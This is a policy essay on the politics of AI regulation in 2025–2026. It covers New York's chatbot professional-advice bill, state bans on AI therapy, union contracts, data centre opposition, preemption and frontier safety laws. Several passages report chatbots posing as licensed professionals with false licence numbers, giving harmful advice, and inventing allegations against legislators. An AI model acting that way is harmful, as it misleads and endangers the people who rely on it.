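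In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026), the senator describes a narrower aim. She cites chatbots that gave users false medical licence numbers, and argues that people could still get general advice from a chatbot that didn't pose as a professional. The bill's original text had no such limit. The sponsor's memo went further, stating that the bill "ensures professional advice is provided only by human professionals", as quoted in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026).

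The Senate's technology committee approved the bill six to none on 25 February 2026, StateScoop reports. The president of the state's main union federation, the AFL-CIO, backed the package of AI bills that included it. The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), from its AI committee, supported the bill but expressed "significant concerns" about covering so many professions at once. The association wanted the legislature to start where health, safety or constitutional rights were at stake. Lawyers would probably still be among the first covered, but a profession seeking the widest possible ban would not ask for this narrower start.

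Business groups opposed the first version. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, warned of frivolous lawsuits, according to Clark's *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (2026). In *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that a chatbot's owner could be liable even if the chatbot stated that it was an AI and not a lawyer. The council asked the sponsors to target impersonation instead.

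On 26 May the New York State Senate printed a rewritten bill under which a company may not "knowingly permit" its chatbot to "impersonate" a licensed professional. The rewrite removed private lawsuits, so only the attorney general could sue, for up to $15,000 a day. The company would not be liable if a user deliberately got round its safeguards. Sponsors kept the rule that telling users they are talking to a machine is no defence. The matching Assembly bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), had 37 sponsors, including Republicans.

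The bill still didn't reach a floor vote. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that the Assembly's version reached its third reading on 1 June, and that the Senate sent its own to the Rules Committee on 5 June, as the session ended. The official history lists no reason for this. Unless lawmakers return to it this month, the bill will lapse with the two-year session, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

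New York lawmakers were willing to restrict chatbots in other ways. In the same week they approved a bill on chatbots that act as companions to minors, which the Assembly passed unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. From 1 January it will ban a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The law does not reserve professional work for anyone.

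### Writers and actors

Workers without a licence have no protected task to defend, so they have to bargain or ask for a new law. Among these workers, Hollywood's writers and actors had the strongest position. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for 118, over issues including pay, streaming and AI.

Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, AI-generated text doesn't count as literary or source material. The rule protects writers' pay, though it looks like a rule about credit. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft can't pay the lower rate for rewriting another writer's script. Suppose an original script pays $100,000 and a rewrite $35,000. Without the rule, the studio could generate a poor script with AI and save $65,000 by calling the writer's work a rewrite. Translation agencies did much the same when they cut rates for correcting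 machine drafts, and translators had no contract to stop them.

Studios also had to tell writers when material came from AI, and couldn't force them to use AI. Writers could use it if the studio agreed. The contract didn't settle whether studios could train AI on scripts, and the union reserved the right to argue that they couldn't.

Actors won a requirement that a studio making a digital copy of an actor for a film get the actor's consent for each use and pay for the days the actor would have spent performing the scenes in person. This removed much of the saving from using a copy. Actors had weaker protection against wholly synthetic performers, who resemble nobody in particular. Studios could still use them but had to notify the union and bargain over them. Video-game performers struck over similar issues from July 2024 and won consent rules the following year.

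These contracts bind only the companies that sign them. An advertising agency or a film-maker abroad can ignore them, so the contracts' value depends on the signatories still making most of the films and series people watch.

Media unions have also sought disclosure laws. In 2026 New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act, by 131 to 1 in the Assembly and 53 to 7 in the Senate. The act would make news organisations tell readers when they use generative AI to create content. Its supporters included the Writers Guilds, SAG-AFTRA and the NewsGuild, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). Disclosure laws cost publishers little and pass easily, but they protect journalists' income only if readers prefer human work enough to pay for it.

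### Drivers and translators

The Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, asked California to require a trained person in every driverless vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The legislature approved such bills by large majorities in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In 2023 he argued that the state's vehicle regulators already had enough authority to keep the trucks safe. Licensing didn't help the drivers, because it restricts who may drive a truck without requiring that a truck have a driver.

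Unlike the therapy laws, the 2023 bill would have required regulators to report, after about five years, on whether the person in the cab was still necessary. That report would have made the safety argument easier to test, though the union also talked openly about jobs.

Translators' associations have mostly published demands. The European Council of Literary Translators' Associations, for example, wants AI developers to disclose their training data, get consent to use it and pay for it. It also wants public subsidies to go to human translations. Governments don't have to respond, and agencies lose nothing by ignoring the demands.

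Copyright offers translators a little more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over pirated books. Literary translators who hold rights in their work could benefit from such cases. But the judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, so the settlement covered only the piracy and created no continuing fee for training. Most commercial translators are in a worse position, because their contracts let the agency or client reuse their sentences. In 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill requiring AI developers to disclose their training data, which could help people discover that they have a claim.

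American labour law widens the gap between screenwriters and translators. Screenwriters usually give up the copyright in their scripts and work as employees of the studio, which lets them bargain and strike together. Freelance translators count as independent businesses, so they risk breaking US antitrust law if they agree on minimum rates. Literary translators may therefore have less power over AI than screenwriters, even when they own the copyright in their translations.

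### Why the results differ

A group does best when it can stop something valuable or when its demands do little harm to powerful opponents. Writers and actors could stop production. Therapists had no similar leverage, but most therapy laws hurt only small companies, and the victims in the chatbot cases, often teenagers, attracted sympathy from both parties. S7263 made much greater demands of much larger companies. Olson's theory applies to AI firms too, since a handful of them with billions at stake can organise at least as easily as a profession.

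Drivers had votes and a large union, but a governor who wanted the industry in the state could overrule the legislature. Translators could not interrupt a valuable process and had no sympathetic regulator, though their incomes have fallen further than those of the therapists who won eight state laws.

### The case for safety

To make the clinicians' case at the Nevada hearing, the social workers described a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after confiding in a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. They also cited a Belgian man who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, and a Google chatbot that told students seeking homework help to "please die".

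These are serious cases, but none involved a therapy app. The Nevada bill's sponsor, Jovan Jackson, who has worked in mental health services for about a decade, told the committee that people could still be friends with an AI. The law would therefore not have covered most of the products in these cases. New York's law on companion features for minors addresses the danger more directly.

Other evidence does concern chatbots that people use for treatment. R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* opposes the Illinois and Nevada laws, but it mentions an eating-disorder chatbot that gave weight-loss tips and another chatbot that, in testing, told a person with a drug problem to take methamphetamine. These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often, or whether chatbots do more harm than human therapists or no therapy.

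Clinicians also give general reasons for a ban. An app has nobody who can notice a crisis and respond. The American Psychological Association has warned that a chatbot may reinforce a person's thinking when a therapist would challenge it. Therapists must keep clients' records confidential, while many apps collect the same kind of information under terms that users never read. A therapist can also lose a licence or face a malpractice suit. Some of these problems, though, call for rules on data or emergency contacts rather than a ban.

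### The charge of protectionism

The libertarian magazine Reason sees a different motive. Its article *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* quotes Gonzalez describing the package that contained S7263 as a response to "the urgent need to protect the workforce". A co-sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, warned that AI could eliminate "entire job sectors overnight" and has proposed requiring employers to apply for permission to use AI and to pay a surcharge when it displaces workers. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told the magazine the bill was "shortsighted at best and protectionist at worst".

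These quotations show that some of the bill's supporters wanted to protect jobs, but Gonzalez was describing several bills together, so they don't show that S7263 was only about jobs. The bill also leaves out accountants, whose office work is highly exposed to AI, and a plan to shelter the professions most at risk would probably have included them.

R Street, a free-market think tank, makes a more practical objection to the therapy laws. The Illinois ban on AI in therapeutic communication applies even when a licensed therapist designs the exercise and reads every message, so it could stop a psychologist from supervising a trial to find out whether a therapy chatbot works. Trials elsewhere have been promising. In a 2025 study of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among users, much more than among people on a waiting list. Researchers monitored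 the conversations, and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, so the result doesn't show that an unsupervised app is as good as a therapist.

R Street overstates its case when it claims that an Illinois life coach may guide a client through a chatbot session but a psychologist may not. The law's exceptions don't mention coaches, and the social workers' association maintains that a coach or app offering therapy under another name is breaking the law. But a coach who avoids mental health can use AI freely, and ordinary people can discuss their troubles with a general chatbot with no professional involved. The strictest limits may therefore fall on the people best able to spot a bad answer.

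Restrictions on AI therapy could also reduce access to care. The American Psychological Association told Congress that AI could greatly expand access, PBS reports, but also warned about bots that pose as psychologists. Hillman calls the idea that AI can fill the shortage of therapists "a dangerous myth". Both could be right for different patients. Someone in a suicidal crisis needs a person, but someone with mild anxiety and no money may get no help at all without a chatbot.

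### Telling safety from protection

Motives are usually mixed, so the text of a rule is a better guide than its supporters' speeches. Four tests help:

- Does the rule also bind unlicensed people?
- Does it lapse if AI proves safe?
- Does it target false claims, or the service itself?
- Who asked for it?

| Test | Illinois therapy law | S7263, first version | S7263, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds unlicensed people? | Yes, except clergy and peer supporters | Older laws already do | Older laws already do |
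| Lapses if AI proves safe? | No | Partly, since harmless answers cause no damages | No, but an honest chatbot is safe from it |
| Claims or service? | Service | Service | Claims |
| Who asked for it? | The social workers' association | A senator, with union and some legal support | The same, after business objections |

The first test is the weakest. A rule that applied only to software would look like an attack on a competitor, and the Illinois law passes because it also covers people. But a profession seeking scarcity rent would also want to keep out unlicensed people. The Illinois association told members that the law closed a loophole that let people without a licence offer therapy under a different title. Closing it may protect patients from quacks, but it also removes some human competition.

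Illinois's law clearly fails the second test. It has no expiry date and gives chatbots no way to earn permission through good results. Lawmakers could amend it, but states rarely repeal licensing rules. Utah's exemptions for AI prescribing, by contrast, end unless the state renews them.

S7263's first version did better on that test than its critics acknowledged, because users could recover only for actual damage. It was still harsher than the law for human professionals. A licensed doctor is normally liable only for negligent mistakes, while an AI company would have been liable for harm from any answer that counted as unlicensed practice, however careful it had been. Companies also don't collect most of the benefit when free advice turns out well, so they would probably have blocked many useful answers to avoid paying for a few bad ones.

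The third test separates the bills most clearly. The rewritten S7263 mainly stops chatbots from posing as doctors or lawyers, which hardly anyone defends, and it would give professionals little protection from honest competition. Illinois reserves the service for professionals even when clients know they would be using AI, so justifying the restriction requires evidence that such clients can't judge the risk. That evidence is reasonably strong for children and people in crisis, and weak for adults who want help with everyday stress.

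A rule deserves closer scrutiny when the profession that benefits from it asked for it, but that doesn't make it a bad rule. Therapists know the dangers of bad therapy better than most legislators do, and they also lose clients to cheap apps. The safety argument is more believable when groups with no fees at stake support the rule, as the civil liberties union did in Illinois.

The ban on supervised use is the hardest part of the Illinois law to defend on safety grounds. It keeps a useful tool from therapists, but it also protects their jobs and pay. If one therapist could supervise chatbots for 500 clients, insurers would need far fewer therapists, and pay could fall as it eventually did for the licence holders in the worked example. The Nevada lobbyist warned senators that insurers already saw AI as "a cheaper therapy option". The ban also prevents a tired therapist from approving 500 conversations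 a week without proper review, which is a real safety concern, but a limit on how many clients one person may supervise would address that and still allow trials.

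## Who allies with whom in AI governance

Groups with different motives often back the same rule. Social workers, who lose clients to chatbots, wanted Illinois to ban AI therapy. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union also supported a ban, though it does not provide therapy. Groups now active in American AI policy include electricians, film actors, bereaved parents and some AI companies, and few of them agree on more than one or two rules.

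### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how groups with different motives can support the same law, using the example of laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought it wrong to sell alcohol that day. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, supported them because they had no legal competitors on Sundays. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers had profits to spend on keeping the law in place.

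The idea also helps explain why rules take odd forms. After 1977, American regulators in effect made all new coal-fired power stations, even those burning low-sulphur coal, install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. A simple limit on emissions would have been cheaper, but eastern mining interests sold high-sulphur coal and would have lost customers, so they joined environmentalists in supporting scrubbers.

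The same reasoning applies to AI therapy. Parents want chatbots to stop harming children, and a law covering only children would achieve that. Therapists gain much more from a law that also covers adults, though they may be right that adults need it.

### What each group wants

The last column of the table is a judgement about what would probably persuade each group to stop fighting.

| Group | Mainly wants | Might settle for |
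|---|---|---|
| Professional bodies | Tasks and titles that only members may use | A law for their own field |
| Office and media unions | Consent, notice and bargaining over AI at work | A good contract |
| Building trades | Data centres built by union members | Union agreements on the sites |
| Creators | Control of their likeness, and pay when AI firms train on their work | Licensing fees |
| Parents | Products that are safe for children | Strict rules for users under 18 |
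| Opponents of data centres | Lower bills, clean air and water, a local say | Developers who pay for their own power, or build elsewhere |
| Advocates of frontier rules | Testing, incident reports and audits for the most capable models | A strong federal law |
| AI firms | One national standard, and fast permits | Light state laws that resemble one another |

Parents are the closest match to Yandle's Baptists, and politicians of both parties want to be seen with them. In September California required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, Levy reports. When New York restricted companion chatbots for minors in October, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media called the law the country's strongest of its kind.

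AI firms are rivals as well as allies. A rule may cost one firm much more than another, so some firms have supported rules that their own trade associations opposed.

### Organised labour divides

Some union members are doing very well out of AI, even though unions might seem the natural leaders of resistance to it. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential building. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction in June was nearly 8% below its level a year earlier. In south-western Pennsylvania, one local branch of the boilermakers' union recruited no apprentices for four years and is now assembling a class of more than 200, according to Fortune (2026).

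The building unions have turned this demand into formal agreements. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million members, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March. It covers training, but NABTU also lists "policy development" and "project entitlement" (getting permission to build). In April the alliance announced the partnership's first labour agreement, for the Stargate data centre in Michigan, and a training scheme with Microsoft, according to NABTU (2026). It has a similar memorandum with Meta, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers*. Construction unions have since led the fight, in the states and nationally, against proposals to pause data centre building.

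The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has taken a middle position. It works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for a national pause on data centres, but has said the union doesn't support a pause. Teachers usually need a licence and mostly work for public employers, so they have less to fear from AI than many office workers do.

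In August an official of an electricians' union branch in northern Virginia argued in the *New York Times* that the public should support data centres if it wants to keep streaming films and using chatbots. Tyler Turner replied in the *Guardian* that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology the centres make possible. Turner is president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, which represents people whose work AI can already do.

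The labour movement is split over AI between workers who gain and workers who lose. AI has made electricians scarcer and bookkeepers' skills less valuable. Electricians can already see their gain in overtime and new apprentices, while many office workers have yet to notice a loss. Olson's theory predicts that the group with the larger and clearer stake will get its way. Leaders of the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, have been reluctant to side with opponents of data centres.

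Mills Rodrigo thinks labour is wasting a chance to lead a popular cause. That may be so, but stopping data centres is an indirect way to protect office jobs. A company that can't build in Virginia can build in Texas or abroad, and an insurer in Virginia can use the resulting AI just as easily.

### Data centres at the ballot box

Opposition to data centres has more voter support than any other part of the backlash. In a Gallup poll that Mills Rodrigo cites, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on the subject, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

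*The anti-AI uprising is here* (Bright, 2026) reports that J. Stuart Adams, the president of Utah's state senate, lost office in June after supporting a huge data centre beside the Great Salt Lake. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a temporary halt on large data centres and made it central to her re-election campaign. In MoveOn's *Tell Schumer and Jeffries*, the campaign group Rural Organizing cites an NBC exit poll to claim that data centres were a major reason Democrats won in Texas.

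These results are weaker evidence about AI itself. Opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water use and pollution, and would have many of the same objections to a smelter. A voter can also reject a local data centre and keep using chatbots that run elsewhere. The movement shows that voters will punish local officials over AI's physical side effects, but not that they would do so over unsafe models or lost jobs.

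### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

Congress moved the other way within a month of the election. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 19 November, and the House passed it on 1 December by 249 votes to 176. President Trump signed it two days later (Geman 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*).

The law speeds up federal permission for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other large projects. It sets tighter deadlines for reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. Projects with little federal involvement don't need this review. Opponents generally have 150 days to challenge an approval in court, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews for energy and infrastructure* (2026). The law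 also makes it harder for a president to cancel permits already granted, which renewable energy companies wanted because the Trump administration had obstructed their projects. It also gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines.

Little of the bill's text is about data centres, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it "very much a data center bill" because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to building data centres. The bill includes provisions meant to make developers pay for their own power and for grid upgrades, and it offers local governments technical advice.

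The permitting bill had an unusual mix of supporters, including fossil fuel and renewable energy companies, the AFL-CIO, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives. In January, the construction labourers' union LIUNA had asked senators for faster permits, saying each delay meant "another day without a paycheck" for its members (*Move Infrastructure, Good Jobs and the Nation Forward*, 2026). Most large environmental groups opposed the bill, including Earthjustice Action and the League of Conservation Voters, as did the civil rights organisation NAACP. Legislators reported that Native American nations feared losing their say over projects. In the House, 46 Democrats voted for the bill and 165 against, and 11 Republicans also voted no (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026).

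The coalition included industries that stood to profit from the bill but lacked most of the advocates who might have backed it on principle. The industries had a public-interest argument, that wind and solar power need new power lines to reach cities, but the best-known climate groups refused to make it. The bill still passed, helped by timing. Supporters expected a harder task next year, when Democrats take charge.

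The law's concessions could also weaken the movement against data centres. People who object mainly to higher electricity bills will have less to protest about if developers pay for the grid. Whether they do depends on how federal agencies write the details, and Geman expects new lobbying battles over them.

### Taxing AI to help workers

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026 to help people who lose jobs. According to Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, the bill would tax the largest technology companies on AI and digital advertising and put the money into a trust fund, the AI Horizon Fund. The fund would pay for training and higher unemployment benefits. A new national service programme would help participants pay licensing and exam fees in fields that depend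 on human judgement and relationships.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes endorsements from Randi Weingarten and Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters. Other supporters include the civil rights leader Al Sharpton, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson. Unions that disagree about data centres can still support this bill because it taxes AI without stopping anyone from building or using it.

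The tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) criticizes the bill for putting a price on "computational processing" but defining a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data. Data size is a poor measure of computing. A three-megabyte photograph would count as 300 units, while a one-page answer that took an AI agent hours to work out would count as one.

R Street Institute's *Licensing the future* (2026) objects that the bill pays people's licensing fees but does nothing to remove unnecessary licences. It cites research in which licensed workers were 24% less likely to change occupation than unlicensed ones, and argues that workers will need to move more often as AI spreads. The criticism is fair, though paying the fees should bring more people into any occupation that doesn't cap its numbers.

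Some House Democrats want the government to create jobs directly. In August Greg Casar of Texas and two colleagues proposed a tax on large AI companies to pay for a Work Protection Administration, according to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the tax rate would rise automatically if unemployment climbed, and that the jobs would be in fields such as house-building, child care and elder care. Both bills resemble the dockers' bargain, except that no group of workers can promise AI companies anything in return for the tax. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

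### Washington against the states

AI firms would rather follow one national standard than fifty state ones. Congress could give them that through preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. The fight over preemption is the clearest case of politicians using exemptions to try to break up an alliance.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn was a particular obstacle because her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. At the end of June she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, the main sponsor, to cut the ban to five years and to exempt state laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Critics objected that the exemptions applied only to laws that didn't burden AI too heavily. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later,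 and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and most of those on data centres. These were the subjects on which the most voters might object to losing state rules.

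Two drafts followed in 2026, including the 269-page Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in the House in June. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

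Senate negotiators produced the second draft in September. It would give AI firms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also override state AI laws. At the end of October, Levy reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI while the states continued regulating it.

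The House and Senate drafts would affect the anti-AI groups very differently. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) explains that the House version deals mainly with developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, and leaves out most companies that only use AI. It would therefore threaten state safety laws for frontier models but probably leave the therapy laws alone, so therapists could ignore it. Under the Senate version, advocates of frontier rules would also lose the state laws, but they would gain a federal power to block models, which no state law now provides. They might reasonably accept that trade, but a profession that lost its state law would get nothing in return.

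### A warning label and a veto

On 20 November, less than three weeks after the election, Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI platform to warn users clearly that its answers may be inaccurate. Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York legislators in 2024, including both of them. The legislature passed it almost unanimously, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026).

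Trade groups that represent OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies lobbied against the bill, warning that it might be unconstitutional. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor about it. Hochul then gave a reason similar to the trade groups' for her veto, writing that the bill took a "one-size-fits-all approach" and might breach free-speech protections by covering artistic works that nobody expects to be factual.

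Industry lobbying probably mattered, but the veto alone doesn't prove it. The free-speech objection is reasonable, since a warning about accuracy makes little sense on a tool for writing fantasy stories. Hochul had also signed other AI laws, including the one on companion chatbots three weeks earlier. The warning would have cost the companies little, because some platforms, such as ChatGPT, already display one, so they may have cared more about the precedent.

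Yandle's argument suggests that the bill was also easy to stop because it had no bootleggers. Nobody earns a living from warning labels, so no organisation stood to gain financially from the governor's signature, and the legislators who voted for the bill had little to lose when she refused. The social workers behind the therapy laws, by contrast, had paid for lobbyists and had members' incomes at stake. Vanel hopes to negotiate a compromise next year. The governor faces a harder test over a stricter pause on data centres, which the legislature passed earlier this year and technology firms strongly oppose. She has until the end of December to sign or veto it.

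### Should safety advocates seek these allies?

Some people want AI rules mainly because of severe risks, such as AI that helps terrorists make a biological weapon or escapes human control. Many voters agree with them, but few act on it. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if development slowed down. Yet only about 3% of participants in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues signed a petition on AI policy.

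People who expect to lose work, or who don't want a data centre next door, have a more immediate reason to act. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, which campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI, told the *Guardian* that data centres provide a "very physical, concrete object of protest". On this view, safety advocates should join the protest and bring their own demands.

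Others think the risks of allying with professionals threatened by AI outweigh the benefits. Anton Leicht, the policy writer who expects Democrats to campaign on jobs, warned safety advocates in 2025 against building a mass movement, partly because they couldn't control where it went. A coalition of threatened professionals may push for laws that reserve jobs and titles for people, which would do nothing to stop a dangerous model.

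Allies may also leave when somebody makes them a better offer. Suppose a bill requires outside testing of powerful models, which would cost AI firms $400 million. A union supports it because one clause, on consulting staff, is worth $50 million to its members. The firms can offer the union a separate agreement worth $100 million to drop its support, and if the bill then fails, both do better than they would have under it. The firms can't make that kind of offer to people who want the testing itself. The building trades' agreements with OpenAI and Meta show that AI firms have something valuable to offer unions, but they don't prove that firms win allies away like this, because those unions already had strong reasons to favour construction.

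### Who backed the frontier laws

The alliance's first test was SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Service Employees International Union both supported it, though it had no provisions to protect their members' jobs. Governor Newsom vetoed it after heavy opposition from technology companies.

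The bill that succeeded, SB 53, was less demanding. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Its sponsors were advocacy groups, including Encode, which young people founded to campaign on AI, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while technology trade associations lobbied against it.

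Anthropic may have gained a little from SB 53 and also believed in it. It had already published a safety plan, so the law required little new work from it and obliged competitors to publish plans too. In that respect Anthropic resembles a "bootlegger", a company that supports regulation out of self-interest. But the law's main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company trying to keep newcomers out would have wanted it to cover small firms as well.

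AI firms and parents lobbied on opposite sides of New York's RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. The firms pressed Governor Hochul to weaken it, while more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children, wrote asking her to sign it unchanged. She signed it in December, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with terms close to California's and to cut the maximum fine for a first offence from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a political fund with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, campaigned against the act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

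As the optimists would hope, the parents backed a law about catastrophes and didn't try to turn it into something else, even though it does little for a teenager with a companion chatbot. They also lost on the point that mattered most to the companies.

Safety rules and job protection can pass in the same state without one weakening the other, as they did in Illinois. A ban on AI therapy, which social workers drafted, became law there in 2025. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Legislators kept the two subjects in separate bills, and the audit requirement will create work for auditors but reserves none for any threatened profession.

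All three frontier laws contain safety rules and none protects jobs, so the fear that displaced groups would take over hasn't come true so far. This is weak evidence, though, because threatened professions did not lead the campaigns for SB 53 or RAISE. The fear of exemptions has better support. Blackburn's deal nearly took child-safety and music groups out of the fight over preemption, and failed only because those groups judged the exemptions too weak.

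The optimists are right that votes matter, but bills may lack support at the governor's desk rather than in the legislature. SB 1047, the RAISE Act, the warnings bill and the driverless truck bills all passed their legislatures comfortably, then went to governors whom companies had lobbied. A larger coalition would help most at that stage, because a governor who vetoed or weakened a bill would risk losing votes at the next election. Hochul's campaign on data centres suggests that governors do respond to such pressure. Whether they would do so on model safety is unknown, because no frontier law has yet had a movement behind it comparable to the one against data centres.

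### Britain

In Britain, creators have led the resistance. In 2025 musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney supported an amendment that would have made AI firms disclose which copyrighted works they trained on. The House of Lords voted for versions of it several times, but the House of Commons removed them each time, and the bill became law without the disclosure requirement.

Protest is now growing in Britain too. Bright, a critic of AI who attended the governing Labour Party's conference in the autumn, says groups that use direct action against AI firms report a surge in new members. Bright heard Chris McDonald, a minister responsible for science and investment, tell a panel that the American backlash against data centres wouldn't spread to Britain because the British are "quite savvy".

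Britain also has no equivalent of the American fight over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Americans who lose in Congress can try fifty state legislatures, and a success in California or Illinois gives AI firms a reason to return to Congress and bargain. British musicians who lose in Westminster have no other legislature to try, because the Scottish and Welsh parliaments have no power over copyright.
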